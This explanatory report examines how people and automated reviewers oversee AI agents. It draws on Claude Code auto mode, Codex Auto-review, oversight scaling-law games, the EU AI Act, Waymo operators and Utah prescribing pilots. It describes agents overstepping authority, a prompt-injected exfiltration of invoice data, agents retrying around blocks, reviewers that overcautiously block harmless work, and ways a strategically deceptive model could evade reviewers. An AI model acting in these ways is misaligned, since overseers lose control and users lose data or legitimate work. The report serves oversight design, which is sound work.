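Nobody knows how to specify such a report in general. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system might misbehave in a way its designers never considered, and a standard form would have no place for it. It is also unclear who would judge whether a report is informative, because operators may not notice what is missing. The company could plant faults in practice tasks and reward reports that reveal them, but the agent would learn to disclose only the kinds of fault somebody had thought of.

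Existing explanations can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one study, participants judged answers that an agent had found on the web. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

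The researchers then built a fuller display around the requirements and assumptions. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent believed it had met, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that incorrect check marks contributed to the false confidence. A report on a deletion should therefore give at least as much space to what the agent assumed or could not find as to what it checked.

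Another option is to restrict the agent to plans the operator can follow. MONA does this by training the agent to take only steps whose value the operator can foresee.

### How supervision fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or detect a "Houdini". The researchers rated their skill in each role with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

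1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard wins 50% of the time against an equal opponent, 36% when it is 100 points behind, 24% at 200 points and 9% at 400.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and greater general ability does not raise skill equally in every game or in both roles. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and estimated how skill in each role rises with it. They calculated how often supervision would succeed against a model with 400 more points of general ability than the original Guard. The calculation allows a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next, and uses the number of links that works best.

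| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

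In the Debate game, judges improved with general ability, but debaters did not become more persuasive. In the Backdoor Code game, attacking improved faster with general ability than detecting did, mostly because stronger models produced working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no harder to spot than the ones weaker models produced.

No people took part, and the models behaved deceptively because they were instructed to. The 400-point figures come from fitted lines, not from a test of a full chain of supervisors. They are therefore not estimates of an operator's catch rate. An agent that makes honest mistakes should also be easier to supervise than one that hides its mistakes. The differences between games are still useful to a designer because they suggest that some forms of supervision remain much more effective than others as the supervised system improves.

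### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can have good reason to trust the results of a system far more capable than they are. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). A day later, the proof also existed in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

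In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that a formal version of the proof had passed computer proof checkers.

A proof checker confirms that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones according to fixed rules. It works equally well whether or not the reader can follow the argument, and no matter how much more capable the system is than the reader. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

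Few of the database agent's requests are like this. Software can confirm that a backup matches the original table row by row, however the agent made the backup, but it can't confirm that the accountant won't need the table in April. The company should use software to check everything it can, so that the operator has time for questions that depend on what people know and want.

### Making requests easier to judge

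*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks about five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that asks about five, because reviewers tire. Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much the database company would gain from fewer requests. Suppose the operator catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests each day and 5% after that. If the agent sends 1,000 requests a day, the operator catches an average of 5.6% of harmful actions. If the agent instead sends ten requests a day, and its sorting finds 90% of the harmful actions, the operator catches about 15% of the total, nearly three times as many. The company would still lose about 17 of the 20 tables at risk over 100 days, compared with 19 if the agent asked about everything.

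Cutting requests keeps operators from getting worse at reviewing, but it doesn't make them good at it. In Yan's study, some participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and received about 11 requests on average instead of 18. Yet they blocked only 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% among those who had to approve everything. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the study was not designed to find out why.

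The company therefore has to put the time it saves into reviewing the remaining requests properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the relevant expertise, adding some deliberate friction, and having reviewers regularly do the work without AI. It also recommends that nobody review work if they benefit from its approval. For example, a manager whose budget pays for storage should not approve deletions.

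The company could also measure its operators' catch rate by occasionally showing them a dangerous command that will never run, as Anthropic does. Fifty such tests a year would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 14%, but not from one of 95%.

Asking operators to approve whole plans can reduce fatigue and reveal dangers that no single step reveals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the coding agent Devin works this way. Since agents don't always keep to their plans, it seems safest to let plan approval cover the harmless steps but require separate approval for each irreversible action.

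Some products also let operators change a proposed action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both simple confirmation and an option to adjust the action or add information before it runs.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that most approval requests in current products show only a one-line command. Even a short command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The same paper examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, people had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave them too little information.

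Showing people what an action would do helps them judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers who each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into "report.csv" and ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

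The researchers compared four ways of presenting such requests:

| What the request showed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

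Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only rearranged that information, may have made no real difference to the catch rate. Rearranging it did not help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where participants approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each display. The participants had more reason to be suspicious than most operators, since half of their requests were bad.

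Even the best display falls short of the 90% catch rate that the company's promise depends on. The display also needs software that records where data came from without relying on the agent's account. When Hossain and colleagues tested that software separately, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so an operator would sometimes see no warning about a harmful action.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

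The European Union's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI systems used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

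None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that maintains a shop's databases would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would.

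Article 14 sets no minimum share of dangerous commands that operators must catch. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and operators might still approve most dangerous commands. The requirement about awareness may be the weakest part. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about a problem evidently did not prevent careless approval, though it may not have caused it.

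## Letting an automated reviewer decide part of the requests

Because many people approve requests without reading them properly, some developers now let a second AI model decide some of them. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which opened as a preview in March 2026 and became generally available in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default.

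### One action's path through auto mode

Suppose the database agent runs on Claude Code, has permission to drop tables, and receives the instruction "clean up the old customer tables". It reads some logs, edits a maintenance script, and proposes a command that drops the customers_2019 table.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system sorts these actions. Reading the logs can't change anything, so it passes by rule. Editing the script also passes, because the file is inside the project folder and version control lets people inspect and undo the change later. The company can add its own rules to allow particular commands, block them or send them to a person. Auto mode suspends the broadest permissions, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.

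No rule covers dropping the table, so the command goes to the automated reviewer. The reviewer first answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this fast check and run immediately. If it flags the command, the same model rereads the same material and reasons before deciding. It compares the command with a list of more than twenty kinds of forbidden action, looks for exceptions, and considers whether the user authorised the command. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The instruction to clean up old tables doesn't name customers_2019, so the second check should block the command.

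### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic wants the reviewer to judge what the agent did rather than what it said about it. If an agent wrote that a table was "definitely unused", a reviewer that read this might believe it. Leaving out tool results keeps hostile text in a file or web page away from the reviewer.

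Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer was also given explanations and tool results, it did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. It missed the fewest harmful actions when it was given only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer may lack facts it needs. It can't determine whether the agent found the name customers_2019 in a query or made it up, and it doesn't receive the query result showing that the table holds last year's invoices. Anthropic has since restored a few of the missing facts without relying on the agent's account. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code itself checks for any and passes the result to the reviewer.

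*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a fuller version of this remedy. The system runs a command provisionally, reports its effects to the reviewer, and keeps the result only if the reviewer allows it. For a deletion, this would be like counting the affected rows in every table before making the change permanent.

### After a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. The database agent might archive the table. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a retry and doesn't interrupt anyone.

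After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking a person again. If the person approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can also clear many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but Anthropic's *Permission modes* specifies that they must name the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can drop tables" would be too vague, and permission to drop customers_2019 would normally cover only that deletion.

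During unattended runs, no operator is available to approve actions. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. Now Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue. An overcautious reviewer therefore no longer ends an overnight run, but an agent trying to delete something can keep proposing new ways to do it throughout the night.

Operators can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't touch the invoices until I've checked them". The reviewer blocks matching actions, but it has to find the instruction in the conversation each time. If the software shortens the history and drops that message, the limit is lost, much as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must always hold.

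### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In each of those cases, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

If 1,000 actions are reviewed a day and nearly all are harmless, the second check reduces false alarms from about 85 to four, but it also lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. The 17% rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

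Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on what the reviewer is checking. If the database agent gets one high-risk action in fifty wrong, it attempts about 73 harmful deletions a year. At these rates, the fast check alone would miss about five of them, and both checks together would miss about 12. If each lost table costs $100,000, the second check adds roughly $760,000 a year in losses but saves only about $148,000 in operators' time, even if every false alarm would otherwise have led to a $5 request. A company that built its own reviewer could therefore use only the fast check for deletions and both checks for everything else. With the fast check alone, ten deletions a day would produce about one false alarm at the average rate, though deletions would probably trigger more.

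In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

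These rates affect whether the company can keep its promise that the yearly chance of losing data is below 4%. Suppose the agent errs once in 10,000 high-risk actions and the reviewer replaces the operator entirely. A reviewer with a 17% miss rate leaves a yearly risk of about 6%. One with an 11% miss rate, which auto mode had in the experiment with 1,053 testers, keeps the risk just below 4%.

### When nobody has said what is allowed

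Misses are far more common when instructions are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people had similar jobs. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that affected something outside the user's authority. Ji and colleagues stress that this figure is not comparable with the 17%, because they designed the tasks to be ambiguous.

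Part of the problem was that the reviewer never checked edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed anything. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects instead. The reviewer also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did check and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. The database company could have the same gap if its backup schedule is a file in the project folder, because the agent could then shorten the backup period from 90 days to seven without review.

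Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated these tasks in November with three products. The reviewers wrongly approved 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba. Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed 24 unauthorised actions while Codex's proposed 84, so the products can't be ranked by these figures.

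In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the agent broke a rule that neither the user nor any tool output had stated. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. On those 132 actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False alarms fell as well, from 42% to 2% in Claude Code. When the agents did the tasks again with the extra sentence, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 attempts. The added sentences came from the answer key, so a user's own description of the limits would probably help less.

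Clear limits were still needed with a stronger reviewer. In Codex and Qwen Code, a more capable model approved slightly more of the unauthorised actions. In Claude Code, the number approved fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second check and the software treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

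For the database agent, the most useful change may therefore be a standing rule, such as "delete only tables that you created in the scratch area". Auto mode, however, encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to clarify what the user wants. This reduces interruptions, but the user's answers would give the reviewer the information it lacks.

The reviewer's verdicts also vary between runs. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times under the original instructions and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent that keeps looking for a way to delete a table can therefore get approval by chance. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of approval, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded before auto mode turned to a person. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower.

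### What the comparison of flagged sessions can show

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%). The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

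The two percentages count only harm at that level or above, but the gap remained at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the test was not randomised. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the monitoring flagged. For example, 24 harmful sessions would be 6.3% of 381 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 1,000. If monitoring flags dangerous attempts even when the reviewer blocks them, the blocked attempts would add harmless sessions to auto mode's total and make it look safer than it is. A better test would assign the mode at random and count serious harm across all sessions.

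The result still matters because, without an automated reviewer, people often don't check actions carefully. According to the same post, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with nearly all permission checks switched off. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who switch off these checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully.

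### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, software that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer judges requests to go beyond those limits and certain other actions that already needed approval. It doesn't by itself give the agent any new permissions.

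*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

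In a separate sample, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. That suggests a false alarm rate of about 0.9%, although some of those refusals may have been right, since people also approve harmful actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, a miss rate of 9.7%. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from real cases, so comparing the two rates doesn't show which reviewer is better.

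| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips the reviewer | Read-only actions and most edits inside the project | Actions that the sandbox and existing rules allow |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions, with a few facts from software | Also the agent's visible updates and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, except in unattended runs | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews within one turn |

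The two companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer reads. Codex's reviewer can use the results of earlier queries and run its own read-only checks, but the agent's account of its work may influence it. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of tool results with nine models. Adding the results cut misses from 9% to 2% when the user's limits were clear, because the reviewer could see who owned what the agent wanted to change. It didn't reduce misses overall when the limits were unclear. So a reviewer needs to know both the user's limits and the relevant facts, although the experiment didn't test how hostile text in the tool results would affect the reviewer.

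Codex's reviewer also weighs authorisation against risk. In one run with clear limits, it approved 16 of 30 unauthorised actions that it had rated as medium risk, even though it had also rated their authorisation as low. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the action was reversible or small. Approving an action for those reasons may be sensible for a scratch file, but a company that means its limits literally would want the reviewer to refuse any action it rates as low authorisation.

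### Errors that the agent and its reviewer share

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may misunderstand a situation the same way the agent does. In Claude Code and Codex, the agent and the reviewer normally come from the same developer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but an automated reviewer may catch a smaller share of them.

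Using a reviewer from another developer should help somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to read the internal activity of pairs of models as they judged the same claims. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. This improvement is modest, and it was measured on factual claims, not an agent's actions. Changing the model also won't reveal a rule that nobody has written down.

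The published miss rates already include some errors that the agent and reviewer share, because the reviewer judged real actions taken by a related model. But Anthropic's 52 cases include only mistakes that somebody noticed. A deletion that the agent, the reviewer and the employee all thought was fine would not be among them.

A person added as a second reviewer would still miss some of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer misses. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it let through. A second reviewer is most useful when it has information the first one lacks. For example, an operator may have heard about the court order, or software may have tested the backup.

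Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

### Decisions the developers leave to people

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and it reserves some requests for a person rather than the automated reviewer. These include any command the company has marked as always needing approval, and the use of certain connected tools that require a person's consent. By default, commands that would erase critical locations, such as a user's whole home folder, also go to a person. In a terminal, the person has two minutes to respond to such a request, and no response counts as a refusal.

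The reviewer can't approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the user asks for them. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

OpenAI leaves users to decide which applications Codex may control on their computer. Users can also overrule the reviewer's refusal, but only for one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company combines the reviewer with fixed rules, restricted internet access and detailed logs. Administrators set requirements that individual users can't change, such as keeping Codex inside the sandbox.

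Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. The database company could combine the reviewer with restricted access by letting it decide on ordinary maintenance commands, but allowing deletions and backup changes only through a separate program that asks the operator first. A command the reviewer approved by mistake could then still corrupt an index, but not drop a table.

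## Setting how often the system stops and when it may act alone

If each review takes one minute, reviewing all 1,000 of the database agent's daily actions would take almost 17 hours, while reviewing only the ten high-risk ones would take ten minutes. The ten minutes do not include the time the agent spends waiting.

Suppose the agent works around the clock and its operator works from nine to five on weekdays. About 24% of requests arrive while the operator is at work. The rest wait until the next morning or Monday, so the average request waits about 15 hours for a one-minute review. If each hour of delay costs the company a dollar, a request costs about $20 instead of $5. Under the designer's cost rule, the agent should ask only when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 4,500, instead of 1 in 18,000.

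The company should try to shorten the wait before accepting that extra risk. Deleting old tables is rarely urgent, so the agent could prepare its deletions overnight, do other work, and submit them all to the operator at nine. The operator would also see related steps together, such as a shorter backup period and a table move. Paying someone to be on call makes sense for the few actions that can't wait, but someone the agent wakes six or seven times a night will soon review requests badly.

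People probably get more done when the system stops less often. Anthropic reports that at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people using it complete about 25% more proposed code changes. But these people chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway.

### When nobody answers

If the operator doesn't answer, an agent can stop, take a reversible step, or go ahead. Suppose a company's disk will be full at four in the morning, and the database can't accept new orders until someone frees space. The agent asks to delete an old table, but the operator is asleep. Stopping would cost the company $20,000 in lost orders by nine. If the deletion has a one-in-fifty chance of destroying data worth $100,000, going ahead has an expected cost of only $2,000. But the agent could move the table to rented storage for $50, and the operator could move it back in the morning.

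The designer should therefore prepare reversible steps for foreseeable emergencies. If no reversible step exists, the company should decide in advance which emergencies justify acting without approval. If the agent judged the urgency itself, a mistake about the disk could lead it to bypass approval.

Silence should not count as approval either. If training rewarded the agent for completed deletions, it might learn to send its requests at night, when operators are less likely to answer. Claude Code avoids this by treating two minutes of silence as a refusal.

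Driverless cars can't always wait for an answer. Waymo's robotaxis can consult human operators in ambiguous situations. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 operators are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They don't watch the cars continuously or drive them.

According to a Waymo letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), a car that sends a question gets advice within seconds on average, but it keeps driving in the meantime and usually settles the question before anyone replies. The car can also reject the advice. If it loses its connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over.

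At the database company, by contrast, the system does nothing to a table until the operator agrees. Letting the system decide makes sense in traffic, where an operator's picture of the road may be out of date by the time the advice arrives. But bad advice can still do harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an operator, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

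The senator's staff asked seven companies how often their cars need help from operators, and all seven refused to say. Waymo replied that requests per mile have fallen, and that the raw number means little because cars also send requests when they could confidently continue. That objection is fair, but the senator had also asked how often an operator's input changes a car's driving plan, and Waymo gave no figure. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on their operators.

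Operators can fall behind when many systems ask at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask an operator to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then announced an update to let them cross such junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

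Average staffing doesn't show whether operators can cope with a crisis. If all 3,000 cars asked at the same moment and each answer took ten seconds, 70 operators would need about seven minutes to reach the last one. A storage failure could lead the database agent to send 300 requests in an hour, which would take five hours to review. The company needs a rule for this. Because changes to a table can usually wait, unlike a car at a junction, the rule could be to block irreversible changes until the operator has cleared the queue.

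### How Utah loosens the limits on AI prescribing

A company would like its agent to ask human operators less often as the agent builds a good record. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system examines scans of patients' faces and prescribes acne treatment. The pilot has three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

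For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a person. To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

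The pilot also limits the harm a mistake can do. It covers only mild to moderate acne, and human clinicians handle any medication not applied to the skin, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. These restrictions may protect patients more than the reviews do.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that loosening limits can be slow. The pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions under the terms of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

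| | Nolla Health: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve each prescription first | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | 10% each month | 5–10% each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. In the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When a physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Under a 95% rule like Nolla's, the system would fail by the first count and pass by the second, so the rule has to define in advance what counts as agreement.

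The physicians also considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it referred to them. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. That may well be sensible, but the system treating patients would then differ slightly from the one reviewed earlier.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately, saying it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents after about three months of operation but considered it too early for firm conclusions.

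The database company could copy the first stage easily, but it would have to change the second, because an operator who reviews a permanent deletion can't undo it, whereas a patient can stop using a cream after a physician spots a mistake. The company could hide each deleted table for 30 days before erasing it, so that the operator could still restore it. A table that the accountant opens only in April would need a longer delay, but the company can't keep records indefinitely if the law requires it to erase them.

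### What a clean record proves

Suppose each case has the same probability p of going wrong, and the cases are independent. The chance of getting through n cases without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small error rates the solution is approximately

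p = 3 / n

After 100 patients without a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without seriously harming any. The true rate for acne treatment is probably much lower, but the evidence for that comes from decades of experience with the drugs, and the pilot adds little to it.

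Without other safeguards, the database agent needs an error rate of about one in 363,000 to keep the yearly chance of a disaster at 1%. To support that figure, it would have to complete about 1.1 million risky actions without a mistake, which is some 300 years of work at ten a day. A single error would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required total to about 1.7 million actions.

Even a first year of 3,650 faultless actions would prove little, because the error rate could still be about one in 1,200. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the second year would be 95%.

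A short record is much more useful for detecting a bad agent than for confirming that an agent is reliable. An agent that gets one risky action in fifty wrong has less than a 5% chance of completing 150 without an error, so the company would probably notice the problem within 15 days. Early stages like Utah's can therefore screen out poor systems, but they can't show that a system is good enough for actions where a single error would be disastrous.

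The company can combine this bound with the cost rule to estimate how long the agent should keep asking about one type of action. Leaving false alarms aside, a clean record brings the upper limit on the error rate down to the rule's threshold, c / (h × L), after

n = 3 × h × L / c

actions. With a $5 request (c), a 90% catch rate (h) and a $100,000 loss (L), that comes to 54,000 actions, or almost 15 years. If the agent first makes a copy that reduces the loss to $100, it needs only 54 actions, which takes less than a week. Making an action reversible is a far quicker way to justify autonomy than waiting for a good record.

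The calculation depends on an accurate record. When the operator refuses a harmful deletion, the company has to count it as an error, because the agent would have carried it out if it had been working alone. The company should also wait long enough for mistakes to come to light before counting an action as faultless.

A software vendor could collect data faster by pooling its customers' records. With 1,000 customers like this company, it would record 1.1 million risky actions in about 110 days. But the customers' databases differ, so a clean record across all of them wouldn't show that the agent would act safely on an unusual one, such as a database that stores payroll in a table called "temp".

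### How long agents work between stops

In practice, people often loosen limits without calculating anything. As Claude Code users gain experience, they turn on full automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Some of these users presumably had good evidence that the agent was reliable, but they could write such rules without it.

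Agents sometimes stop on their own initiative. In its study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Many of the stops also had little to do with risk. Claude Code made 21% of its stops to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 12% to ask for missing passwords or access.

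In the study, Claude Code's median stretch of work before stopping lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

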